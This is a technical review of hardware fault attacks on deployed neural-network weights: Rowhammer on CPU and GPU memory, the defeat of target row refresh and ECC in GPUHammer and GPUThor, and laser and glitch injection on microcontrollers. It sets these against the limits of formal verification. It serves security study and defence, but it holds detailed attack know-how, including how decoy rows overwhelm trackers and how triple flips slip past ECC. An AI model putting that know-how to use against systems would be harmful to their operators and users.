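# Bit-flip and fault-injection attacks on the weights of deployed neural networks

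## Stored weights, running weights and what a proof covers

A neural network computes its outputs by combining its inputs with many learned numbers, called weights. The term also covers biases, the constants that the network adds to its sums. While the network runs, memory stores these numbers as bits. A physical fault can cause a bit flip, which changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, without any authorised write. Fault injection means causing such errors on purpose, with particular patterns of memory access, with a laser, or by disturbing a chip's supply voltage or clock. In published experiments, a few dozen flips, and in some cases a single one, have wrecked a network's accuracy or planted hidden behaviour in it.

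These attacks are a problem for any assurance that depends on the exact values of the weights, and mathematical proof is the strictest such assurance. A proof about a network f_θ with weights θ establishes that the output f_θ(x) meets some requirement for every input x in a set X. The proof uses the stored weights, which are the values of θ in a file. The output a user receives comes from the running weights, which are the bits that memory holds when the computation reads them. If the two differ, the proof is still correct for the network in the file, but it does not cover the network that produced the user's output.

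Fault attacks began in cryptography. A fault in the middle of an encryption changes an intermediate value, and the faulty result carries information about the secret key. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, note that an attacker may need only a few encryptions to recover a key this way. In 2014 Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer, in which repeatedly activating one row of DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, flips bits in nearby rows. DRAM holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. With Rowhammer, a program could cause faults without anyone touching the machine. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, applied fault attacks to neural networks with two methods that *SNIFF* (2020) summarises. The single bias attack changes one bias to force a misclassification, and the gradient descent attack alters the weights using the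 kind of calculation already used to craft deceptive inputs. Both were carried out only in software. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), the 2017 work named lasers and Rowhammer as possible means but tested neither. Breier and colleagues gave the first physical demonstration a year later, on a small microcontroller. Much of the later literature still relies on simulated flips, bits that researchers change in software to study the effect. Physical flips, which come from real hardware faults, are harder to obtain because an attacker cannot flip just any bit at will.

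### What the verifier sees

A specification is a precise statement of the outputs a network must give for a stated set of inputs. The most studied example, local robustness, requires the network to assign the same class to every image in X, the set of images within a small distance ε of a correctly classified image x*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, express this by subtracting each class's score from the score of the correct class. The specification is then f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for all x in X, where the inequality applies to every difference.

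Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe each task in this annual competition for verification tools as a network file in the ONNX format, a specification file in the VNN-LIB language that describes a counterexample, and a time limit. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description, and refutes it by producing one that does. A sound verifier never approves a false property, and a complete one settles every case given enough time. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which suggests how much the field cares about soundness. The task does not describe the memory in which the network will later run.

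One well-known gap between proof and deployment exists even without a hardware attack. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The competition's organisers specify which software checks counterexamples and don't penalise outputs that miss the constraints by up to 10^-4. Szász and colleagues consider the gap more serious. They write r(x; θ, E) for the network as computed in an environment E, which includes the number format, hardware and order of operations, and show that r can differ arbitrarily from f. They built networks that misbehave only in a particular environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

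In their notation, θ is the same on both sides. Bit flips break that assumption too, so the user receives r(x; θ′, E), where θ′ is the running weights. Even a verifier that modelled the rounding of E perfectly would have proved its result for θ rather than θ′.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explicitly includes weight faults in the problem. Let W be the set of all weight vectors that faults could produce. The attacker wants to know whether some θ′ in W and some x in X together give an unsafe output, and the certifier has to show that no such pair exists. An ordinary proof is the case where W contains only θ. Wurm observes that robustness in the verification literature has meant robustness to input changes, whereas these faults change the weights. To guarantee that the running network meets the specification, one must either prove the specification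 for all of W, which for flips within a stated limit amounts to proving bit-flip tolerance, or make sure that θ′ stays equal to θ.

### From the file to the arithmetic units

On disk, the weights are an ordinary file. A loading program usually maps this file into its address space, and as the program touches each part, the operating system reads that part into the page cache, an area of main memory that holds recently used file data. *vLLM*, a widely used program for serving language models, by default loads its memory-mapped weight files into main memory before sending them to the graphics processor (GPU), according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time. *UMLoad* (2026) describes how the loader allocates GPU memory, then fills it from the mapped file, sometimes through an intermediate buffer. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) finds that the common software frameworks allocate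 their own storage and make a second copy even on machines where the GPU could read the file's pages in place.

By the time the first request arrives, the same weights may exist on disk, in the page cache and in GPU memory, but the computation uses only the copy in GPU memory. GPU memory is also DRAM, on chips beside the processor. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) explain in *GPUHammer* that data pass from this DRAM into a cache that the whole GPU shares, then into smaller caches private to each group of arithmetic units. These caches are far too small to hold a large model, so a language model that serves few requests at once has to reread each active weight matrix from DRAM for every token, or word fragment, that it produces. A flip in DRAM can therefore enter the computation almost immediately.

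If the operator checks the file's cryptographic hash when loading it, a match shows only that the bytes were correct when the hash function read them. A later flip changes neither the file nor the result of the check. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) exploited this limitation by attacking the page cache. When software modifies a cached page, the operating system marks the page as changed and later writes it back to disk. A flip involves no write, so the system doesn't mark the page, leaves the disk copy unchanged and keeps supplying the altered page to any program that opens the file.

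If the flip is in the page cache, hashing the file a second time would probably detect it, since an ordinary read of the file would return the altered page. If the flip is in GPU memory, a second hash would not detect it, because the disk copy and the page cache are both intact. Only a check of the GPU's own copy could find the difference. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that changes in volatile memory escape any inspection of the model before deployment and leave no forensic traces.

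A defender also needs a safe place to keep a reference value. *RADAR* (2021), which proposes a detection method, assumes that an attacker can reach weights in DRAM but cannot reach the processor's small on-chip memory or corrupt the operating system's core. Networks that take up megabytes or gigabytes must be stored in DRAM, so under this assumption their weights are exposed and only something much smaller, such as a set of checksums, can be kept where the attacker cannot reach it.

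### What one flip does to a number

The harm from a flip depends heavily on how the bits encode the weight. A quantised network stores its weights as small integers, typically of 4 or 8 bits, together with a scale factor Δ. With 8 bits b₇ to b₀ the weight is

w = Δ × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀).

The leading bit counts negatively, so it acts as a sign bit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of 85, which is 01010101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11010101, which is −128 + 85 = −43. If the step size Δ is 0.01, the flip changes the weight from 0.85 to −0.43.

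They also work through a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and 4-bit weights. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons give (0, 1) and the outputs are 0 and about −0.14, so the first class wins. One output weight has the integer value −1, or 1111 in binary. Flipping its sign bit gives 0111, which is 7, the largest value the format allows. The outputs become 0 and 1, so the second class wins.

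Integers do limit the damage. In this scheme Δ is the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 127, so the worst single flip, which moves a weight by 128Δ, changes it by barely more than the layer's largest weight. Floating-point formats have no such ceiling. They store a sign, an exponent E and a fraction m (the mantissa), and the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − bias) × 1.m,

where the bias is a fixed offset. FP16, a 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and a bias of 15. In 0.5 the exponent field is 01110, or 14, which gives 2^−1. Flipping its top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent and therefore multiplies the weight by 65,536, whatever its fraction. FP32, with 8 exponent bits, is worse: the same flip adds 128 to the exponent.

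| Format | Bit that flips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer (in units of Δ) | lowest | 85 | 84 |
| 8-bit integer (in units of Δ) | sign | 85 | −43 |
| FP16 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.5 | about 0.5005 |
| FP16 | sign | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| FP16 | top exponent bit | 0.05 | about 3,277 |
| FP16 | top exponent bit | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| FP32 | top exponent bit | 0.5 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Flipping a lower exponent bit changes a weight less, but the change can still be large. Breier and colleagues calculate that a flip in the middle of an FP32 exponent turns 2.43 into 622.08, a factor of 256. The direction of the flip also matters. A weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight far larger. If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern the standard reserves for infinity and "not a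 number". For weights of 2 or more, the top bit is already 1, and flipping it makes the weight tiny.

Lin and colleagues measured the difference with physical flips on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU running FP16 image classifiers. They used four of the six memory cells they had found that Rowhammer could flip from 0 to 1. For each cell, they shifted the model in memory 50 times, so that the flip struck a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and a single flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% with one and 0.02% with the other, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give. The other two lined up with mantissa bits, and the lowest accuracy was 80.24%. Taking the worst of 50 overstates what one random flip does. Still, the attacker hardly had to choose the weight, because with one of the exponent cells, eight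 attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average across five networks.

This contrast led researchers to regard quantisation as a partial defence. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in it. A quantised network rarely quantises everything to 8 bits. Its biases often remain 32-bit integers, and a flip in bit k of a bias with scale s moves it by s × 2^k, with k as high as 31. In six image and audio networks, a random flip in a typical bias tensor (a tensor is one array of weights) changed the outputs 65 to 12,000 times as much, in mean squared terms, as a flip in a typical 8-bit tensor. The 8-bit tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so random flips mostly miss the biases, but an attacker can target them.

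### Access, knowledge and aim

Attackers differ first in how they reach the memory. An attack can work with as little access as an ordinary program has on the same machine. Lin and colleagues assume a tenant who takes turns with the victim on a cloud GPU and has only normal user rights. They also assume that the operator has switched off ECC, the error-correcting code that lets memory repair or detect a limited number of flipped bits per word. That condition has since loosened. ECC was sufficient against the first four GPU attacks, but *GPUThor* (2026) directs stronger access patterns at GPUs that use it.

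The second route is privileged software. *Lightning* causes faults through the software controls for a processor's voltage and frequency. An attacker who controls the operating system could normally overwrite the weights directly, so this route matters mainly where hardware shields the model's memory from the operating system. An attacker who starts without that control can sometimes gain it, as in GPUBreach, a GPU attack that used bit flips in page tables to take over the whole system. The third route is physical contact, which suits devices that an attacker can buy, steal or open. Laser attacks also require special equipment and a chip with its packaging removed.

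Attacks differ just as much in what the attacker must know about the model. Tol and colleagues assume knowledge of the architecture, all the weights and a small set of test images, but not the training data. Roy and colleagues defend the same assumption by noting that many deployed models are public downloads. An attacker's knowledge of the weights can become outdated if the operator keeps training the model. The bias attack of Abumandour and colleagues needs only the architecture, and under ideal placement of the flips it reduced each of ten models, four of them language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. A Rowhammer attacker must also map the vulnerable cells in the particular memory chip first, because these cells are sparse and differ from one chip to the next, even within a product line.

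An attacker's crudest aim is to lower accuracy on all inputs, which is also the easiest to notice. A more selective attacker wants a chosen output on particular inputs and normal results elsewhere. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Attacks on language models can also have an economic aim. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses flips to keep a model from ending its answers, which raises the bill for a customer who pays by the token.

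The attacker's aim affects whether the altered weights violate the specification. Flips that ruin accuracy will almost certainly violate robustness around ordinary test images. A backdoor may not, because an image with a visible trigger can lie well outside every set X that the verifier checked. The running network could then satisfy the whole specification and still produce the attacker's chosen output on images with the trigger.

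### Lasting and transient faults

A bit flip in DRAM persists because the memory controller's regular refreshes restore the charge for whatever value each cell now holds, even if that value is wrong. Every later inference uses the altered weight until something overwrites it or the operator reloads the model from an intact copy. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) contrasts weights with the cache in which a language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, where a flip affects only the requests that share the damaged block.

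A transient fault disrupts a computation without changing memory. In the experiments of Breier and colleagues, a laser pulse made the microcontroller skip one instruction while it computed a neuron's output. For the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the result was always zero. The weights were still correct, so the next run without a pulse would have been correct too. The attacker therefore has to inject a fault at the right moment each time they want an effect. They also need a good target, since *Lightning* finds that trained models withstand random transient faults but fail when the faults hit certain sensitive components.

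The two kinds of fault need different descriptions in a proof. A lasting flip replaces θ with a fixed θ′, so one can ask whether f_θ′ meets the specification. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so a lasting flip is present at every position, as Wurm stresses. A fault in a single read may corrupt the weight at only one position. The resulting function may be one that no stored weights could produce, in which case even a proof for every θ′ in W does not cover it. The distinction also matters for integrity checks, which test whether data in memory have changed. A check that rereads the weights can find a lasting flip the next time it runs, though the network may have answered many requests by then. The same check will miss a transient fault, because the stored bits are unchanged.

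## How Rowhammer flips bits in computer and GPU memory

How many bits a Rowhammer attacker can flip, and which ones, depends on the memory chip and on two protections against errors. A proof that a network tolerates any k bit flips helps only if these limits prevent the attacker from flipping more than k.

### Charge, refresh and the activation count

A DRAM chip arranges its cells in rows and groups thousands of rows into a bank. Each cell is a capacitor connected to a transistor, and a wire called the wordline runs along the row and switches on all its transistors at once. To read even one byte, the memory controller has to activate the whole row, which copies its contents into the bank's row buffer. The buffer holds one row at a time, so the controller must close that row before it activates another in the same bank.

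Charge leaks out of the capacitors even when nothing disturbs them, so the controller frequently issues refresh commands. Each command restores the charge in some of the rows, and together they cover the whole memory within a period called the refresh window. The window is 32 to 64 milliseconds for ordinary computer memory and 32 milliseconds or less for GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards. Lin and colleagues measured about 23 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A6000.

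Rowhammer speeds up the leakage of charge in a memory cell until the cell loses its value before its next refresh. The attacker repeatedly activates one row, the aggressor, and cells in a nearby row, the victim, lose or gain charge even though the attacker never accesses that row. Each activation swings the voltage on the aggressor's wordline. According to *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security* (2026), the resulting electric fields inject a few electrons into the silicon beneath neighbouring cells, and some of them reach a victim's capacitor and drain it. The leakage under hammering can be much larger than the slow loss at rest. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Wordline Voltage* (2022) describes a second mechanism, crosstalk, in which adjacent wordlines act as an unwanted capacitor, so a voltage change on one disturbs the other and worsens the leakage around its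 cells. A single activation has almost no effect, but the effects of repeated activations add up until the next refresh resets them.

The Rowhammer threshold is the number of activations within one refresh window that produces the first flip. It differs between vendors, models, generations and individual chips, as *BlockHammer* (2021) notes, partly because the distance between wordlines differs. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) gives the lowest thresholds as 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the later DDR4 and 4,800 for low-power LPDDR4. Memory has become easier to hammer as cells have shrunk and moved closer together, but these figures exaggerate the trend. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) explains that the DDR3 figure counts activations of a single aggressor, while the other two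 count activations per aggressor, with one aggressor on each side of the victim. The total therefore fell from 139,000 activations for DDR3 to 9,600 for LPDDR4, a factor of about 14 instead of 29.

### Which cells flip, and whose data they hold

The few cells that hammering can flip usually flip in only one direction. True cells store a 1 as charge, so losing that charge changes them from 1 to 0, while anti-cells store a 0 as charge and change from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues found six cells that flipped from 0 to 1 and two that flipped from 1 to 0, and one bank contained both kinds.

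The physics behind the flip direction is not fully settled. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) describes device-level models in which electrons from one neighbouring wordline drain a charged cell, while the wordline on the other side pulls electrons away, which has the opposite effect. When an attacker hammers both sides, these models predict flips from 1 to 0 only. The paper compares such predictions with measurements on real chips because the two do not always agree.

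The direction of a flip matters to an attacker because a cell that can only flip from 0 to 1 is useless if the weight already has a 1 there. The data in the surrounding cells also matter. An aggressor row full of low voltages increases one of the leakage currents in its neighbours, and in *GPUThor*'s experiments more than half of all flips appeared when the victim rows held only 1s and the aggressor rows only 0s. Those flips must have gone from 1 to 0, whereas the most destructive change to a floating-point weight is a flip from 0 to 1 in a top exponent bit.

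An attacker maps the weak cells by profiling the memory, which in principle means filling their own memory with known data, hammering it, and reading it back to see what changed. A weak cell tends to flip again under the same conditions, so the attacker can reuse the map.

The attacker must also get the victim's data onto a weak cell while still controlling a row close enough to hammer it. Attackers usually do this by releasing the memory that contains the cell and relying on the system to give it to the victim. This worked for Lin and colleagues because a memory manager common in machine-learning software immediately reuses released memory. They also found that the GPU kept the same physical layout between runs for very large allocations, so their map stayed valid after a restart. A driver that shuffled the layout, or a memory manager that delayed reusing released memory, would make placement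 much harder, though either could reduce speed or use more memory.

Even a well-placed attacker cannot freely choose which bit of a weight to flip. That memory manager places data in steps of 256 bytes, a multiple of the two bytes in a 16-bit weight and the four bytes in a 32-bit weight, so moving the model changes which weight lies on a weak cell but not which bit of that weight. None of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack that destroyed 16-bit models had little effect on 32-bit ones. Lin and colleagues expected more profiling to find a suitable cell.

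The attacker and victim must also have data in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature prevents this by giving each tenant separate memory channels, and its confidential computing feature does so by giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Either would have stopped Lin and colleagues from tampering with another tenant's data.

### Target row refresh and the first flips in GPU memory

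Since DDR4, manufacturers have built a defence called target row refresh (TRR) into the memory chips. A small tracker samples the rows that the controller activates most often. When a refresh command arrives, the chip uses part of the refresh time to refresh the neighbours of those rows, which restores the charge that hammering drained. If the tracker identified every aggressor row in time, no victim row would reach its threshold.

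However, the tracker has room for only a few rows. In 2020, the TRRespass attack defeated it by activating many decoy rows along with the real aggressors, so that some aggressors went untracked. Blacksmith (2022) made the attack much stronger by activating the aggressors more often than the decoys, producing up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4. Attackers also learned to synchronize their accesses with the refresh commands, so that the tracker keeps failing in the same way.

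Each decoy row takes up some of the attacker's time. Activations in the same bank must be at least about 45 nanoseconds apart, so all the rows in the pattern share roughly 700,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. The limit is tighter on GPUs, whose memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to answer a request, four to five times as long as a CPU's. A simple hammering program on the A6000 managed only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, or 5,000 for each of 20 rows, which is too few to flip bits in most memory.

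In 2025, Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, which has its own memory chips. They used the GPU's ability to keep many requests in progress at once to reach about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. With ECC switched off, they hammered four banks of an RTX A6000's memory for about 30 hours each. Eight of the roughly 4.3 billion cells in those banks (half a gigabyte) flipped, with at least one flip in every bank.

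The lowest threshold among the eight was about 12,300 activations, close to earlier figures for DDR4. Lin and colleagues also worked out that the tracker can follow 16 rows in each bank. When they hammered the row next to a known weak cell together with up to 15 other rows, the cell never flipped, but it did with 16 or more others.

These numbers largely explain why the attack found so few flips. It had to stay in step with the refresh commands, which limited it to about 393,000 activations per refresh window. In the largest pattern, 24 rows shared these equally, so each row got about 16,400. An aggressor could therefore flip only cells with thresholds below about 16,400. The weakest cell needed 12,300, so all eight flips fell within a narrow band. The small number of flips, which made the A6000 look fairly safe, reflected the attacker's limited rate of hammering as much as the strength of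 the cells.

### One, two and three flips under ECC

ECC repairs flipped bits when the processor reads the data, whereas target row refresh is meant to prevent the flips. The usual kind of ECC, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two.

For example, a 4-bit weight of −5 is 1011 in binary. An eight-bit word with places numbered 0 to 7 can hold these four data bits, in order, in places 3, 5, 6 and 7, with check bits in places 1, 2 and 4. The controller sets the check bits so that the exclusive-or (binary addition without carrying) of the place numbers of all the 1s is zero. It then sets the bit in place 0 so that the total number of 1s is even. For −5, the stored word has four 1s, in places 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the exclusive-or of those place numbers is zero.

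When the controller reads the word, it computes both quantities again:

| Places that flip | Exclusive-or | Number of 1s | What the controller does | Weight delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | even | nothing | −5 |
| 3 | 3 | odd | flips place 3 back | −5 |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | even | reports an uncorrectable error | none |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 7 | odd | flips place 7 | 6 |

With a single flip, the exclusive-or is the number of the flipped place, so the controller can correct the error. With two flips it is 6, but flips in places 2 and 4, in 1 and 7, or in 0 and 6 would give the same result, so the controller can detect the error but cannot locate it. With three flips, the checks give the same result as a single flip in place 7. The controller therefore flips that correct bit, and the word now satisfies both rules with four wrong bits. The controller logs a successful correction, and the network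 receives 6 instead of −5.

An attacker therefore needs three flips in the same word to get past ECC. Two flips normally crash the program or the machine, so simple trial and error would cause repeated crashes. ECCploit (Cojocar and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem on servers with DDR3 memory, and ECC.fail (Kamadan and colleagues, 2025) did the same on DDR4 servers. On those machines, a read took measurably longer when ECC corrected a bit, so the attacker could find single flips without causing a crash. The attacker could choose the data so that only some of the weak cells in a word could flip, locate the cells separately, and let them all flip together only in the final attack.

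DDR5 chips have on-die ECC, which corrects errors before the data leave the chip. Phoenix (2025), by Meyer and colleagues, still flipped bits in this memory. Like Blacksmith, it activates aggressors and decoys unevenly, and it corrects its timing when it drifts out of step with the refresh commands. By 2025, researchers had broken both target row refresh and ECC on computer memory, but only target row refresh on GPUs.

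### GPUThor and the defeat of ECC on a GPU

When GPUHammer appeared, Lin's team warned that an attack with more bit flips might overwhelm ECC, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The team built such an attack a year later, and Lin, Qu, Rajeev and Saileshwar published it as *GPUThor* in August 2026 for the security conference ACM CCS.

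The new attack brought Blacksmith's uneven hammering to GPUs. Earlier attempts had failed because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into a single activation, which evened out the pattern. The team found a way to issue requests that the GPU does not merge. They also found that target row refresh on these chips acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, while earlier GPU attacks had assumed that it acts in every one. The longer gaps let them activate an aggressor about 110,000 times per refresh window, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. When they raised the aggressor's share further, too few decoys were left to push it out of the defence's tracker, and the flips became less reliable.

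They hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, for 24 hours per bank. With ECC off they found:

| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Lowest threshold | 16-byte chunks with two flips | With three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 12,400 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 13,600 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 15,800 | 306 | 2 |
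| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 12,300 | 53 | 0 |

GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte. The A5000, the most vulnerable of the four, produced about one flip per second under the best data pattern, yet its lowest threshold was higher than those of the other three. The lowest threshold reflects only the weakest cell found and is a poor guide to how many others are almost as weak.

The double flips matter most for ECC, and their number is close to what chance would produce. If n flips land at random among N chunks of memory, about n²/2N chunks will contain two. The four A5000 banks contain 16.8 million 16-byte chunks, so 94,389 flips should produce about 266 doubles. The team counted 306. For the A6000, the formula gives 49, and they counted 53. ECC had worked against the earlier GPU attacks because their flips were so rare. GPUHammer's eight flips would have produced about one double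 in a million such campaigns. The number of doubles grows with the square of the number of flips, so a 7,000-fold increase in flips on the A6000 made doubles about 50 million times more common.

The team could test this prediction with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which it owned. It had rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that left ECC off and did not let customers enable it. In four banks of the A6000, the team recorded 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of hammering, and one case in which ECC turned three flips into four and reported a correction. From the pattern of errors, the team inferred that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. A full SECDED code could not have exactly this layout, because eight check bits can guarantee both single-error correction and double-error detection for at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes contain 128. Either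 the real layout is different, or ECC would miscorrect a few double flips as single ones.

An uncorrectable error stops every program on such a card until someone resets the card. The team estimated that, with recovery taking about 20 minutes, continuous hammering would make a cloud machine unavailable for over a fifth of the day. The A6000 flagged itself as eligible for replacement after nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce.

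The *GPUThor* team gained root access, meaning full administrative control, on the host computer with ECC enabled, but only through the A6000. They did it by corrupting the tables that the GPU uses to locate data in memory. Press reports disagree about whether the attack went further than crashes, and the paper supports neither version. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), an ordinary program gains full control of the host computer on all four cards with ECC enabled, while Kaspersky's article on *GPUThor* calls this kind of attack "largely theoretical".

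The result also depended on the kind of error. With the silent triple flip, they gained root even when the host had its IOMMU enabled, which limits the parts of the computer's memory a device may reach. The double flips were harder to use because the GPU shuts down after detecting one. But the shutdown takes up to 10 milliseconds, and running programs can still read the corrupted data during that time. That was long enough to gain root, though only on a host with the IOMMU disabled. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable. Finding usable cells took about four days, and the final step took under two minutes. The attacker had the card to itself in these tests, so they do not show an attack on another tenant's data with ECC on.

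The error counts vary between accounts too. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a single bank, a rate of one error every two hours. These figures probably come from an earlier version of the paper, which now covers four banks.

ECC still prevents the easiest attack on a network's weights, a single flip in an exponent bit, because it corrects the bit before the computation uses it. To change a weight silently, an attacker needs three flips in the same small chunk of memory, and the A6000 campaign produced only one such case. The team did not choose where these flips occurred or use them on a model. An attacker with root on the host can overwrite any weight directly, so the rarity of triple flips protects the weights only if the few that occur cannot be used to gain root.

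### NVIDIA's guidance and the memories tested so far

NVIDIA's first security notice, in July 2025, recommended ECC and cited Lin and colleagues' finding that it stopped GPUHammer. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell. ECC is often off on GDDR6 cards, partly because its check bits take up about 6.5% of the memory and it slows programs down. Lin and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs.

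NVIDIA issued a second notice in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, summarised for its members. NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, use data-centre products where they need higher assurance, and review how they share GPUs between users. It also advises them to watch for ECC errors, unexpected resets and memory rows that the card has taken out of service. OSG adds that neither ECC nor a driver update is sufficient by itself.

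Monitoring should catch a careless attacker, since thousands of single flips leave thousands of corrections in the log. But *GPUThor* reports that the counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and that a silent triple flip does not cause the card to retire the row. Lasting fixes would require new hardware. One candidate is a separate counter for every row, so that decoys would have no shared tracker to overwhelm. Another is a stronger code that corrects several flips per word, though it would use more memory and bandwidth.

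How many existing GPUs are vulnerable is hard to say, because the two Toronto studies found flips on only four models:

| Memory | GPUs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | flips on all four |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, Ada-generation workstation cards | no flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | no flips |
| HBM2 | A30 | no flips |
| HBM2e | A100 (GPUHammer only) | no flips |
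| HBM3, HBM3e, GDDR7 | none | unknown |

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked DRAM chips and is the usual choice for data-centre GPUs. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested. The paper's discussion section states that every GDDR6 card tested from the GA10x family, the Ampere chips in the four workstation cards, had flips, but its appendix lists two cards from that family, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, with none. A card's generation and memory type are therefore not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

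The clean results are also weaker evidence than the positive ones. GPUThor hammered one gigabyte on each of these other cards, using patterns tuned to the target row refresh of the vulnerable ones. A card with a different tracker might resist those patterns but be vulnerable to others. Laboratory tests have flipped bits in HBM2 chips at around 20,000 activations, so stacked memory is not inherently immune. Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which reduces the damage from crashes, but they still rely on SECDED and could miscorrect a triple flip if an attacker caused one. HBM3 and GDDR7 memory, as in the H100 and the RTX 5090, also has on-die ECC, which would correct single flips before any test program could see them. A clean result on those chips would therefore not show how close their cells had come to a double or triple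 flip.

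## Laser, voltage and clock faults on embedded chips

Rowhammer works only on DRAM, and many devices that run neural networks have none. A microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, typically stores the network's weights in flash memory, which retains data without power, and holds its working data in SRAM, a fast memory that needs no refreshing. An attacker close to the device can disturb it with light, a magnetic pulse, or an irregular supply voltage or clock. The disturbance can change a stored weight, as Rowhammer does. It can also change only the copy the processor has just fetched, or a result it computes from correct weights.

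### How each method causes an error

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. Between ticks, signals travel through the logic gates, and at each tick the registers latch whatever values have arrived. A voltage glitch, a brief drop in the supply voltage, slows the gates so that a signal arrives late. A clock glitch makes a tick come early. Either way, a register latches an old or half-finished value. A processor may then produce a wrong number or effectively skip an instruction.

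To glitch the voltage, an attacker needs access to the chip's supply line, which a switch can briefly connect to ground. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which attacks decision trees on a microcontroller, used a tool with a timing resolution of 5 nanoseconds. One instruction on a 16 MHz microcontroller takes 62.5 nanoseconds, so the glitch can be timed to within a fraction of one instruction. Targeting a specific part of the chip is harder, because the voltage drop affects everything on the same supply. According to *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026), clock glitches are harder to carry out than voltage glitches because the attacker must reach the clock distribution network, but their effects are more predictable. Neither type of glitch always requires physical access. *DeepBaR* (2024) describes two earlier attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, that used power-management software to make ARM processors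 skip instructions.

Electromagnetic fault injection uses a small coil held near the chip. A sudden current in the coil changes the magnetic flux Φ through loops of the chip's wiring, which induces a voltage −dΦ/dt in them. The pulse can flip bits in registers and memory or disturb signals in transit. The attack needs no electrical contact, and the chip can stay in its package. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used a converted 3D printer to position a commercial pulse generator.

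A laser induces a current directly in the transistors it strikes, though it usually needs a clear path to the bare silicon. In SRAM, this current can flip a stored bit. *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) explains why flash memory reacts differently. The charge in a flash cell controls how much current flows when the chip reads it, and the chip reads a 1 if that current exceeds a reference level. The laser's current adds to the cell's own, so a stored 0 reads as 1, while a stored 1 still reads as 1. This one-way error, called a bit-set, does not change the charge in the cell.

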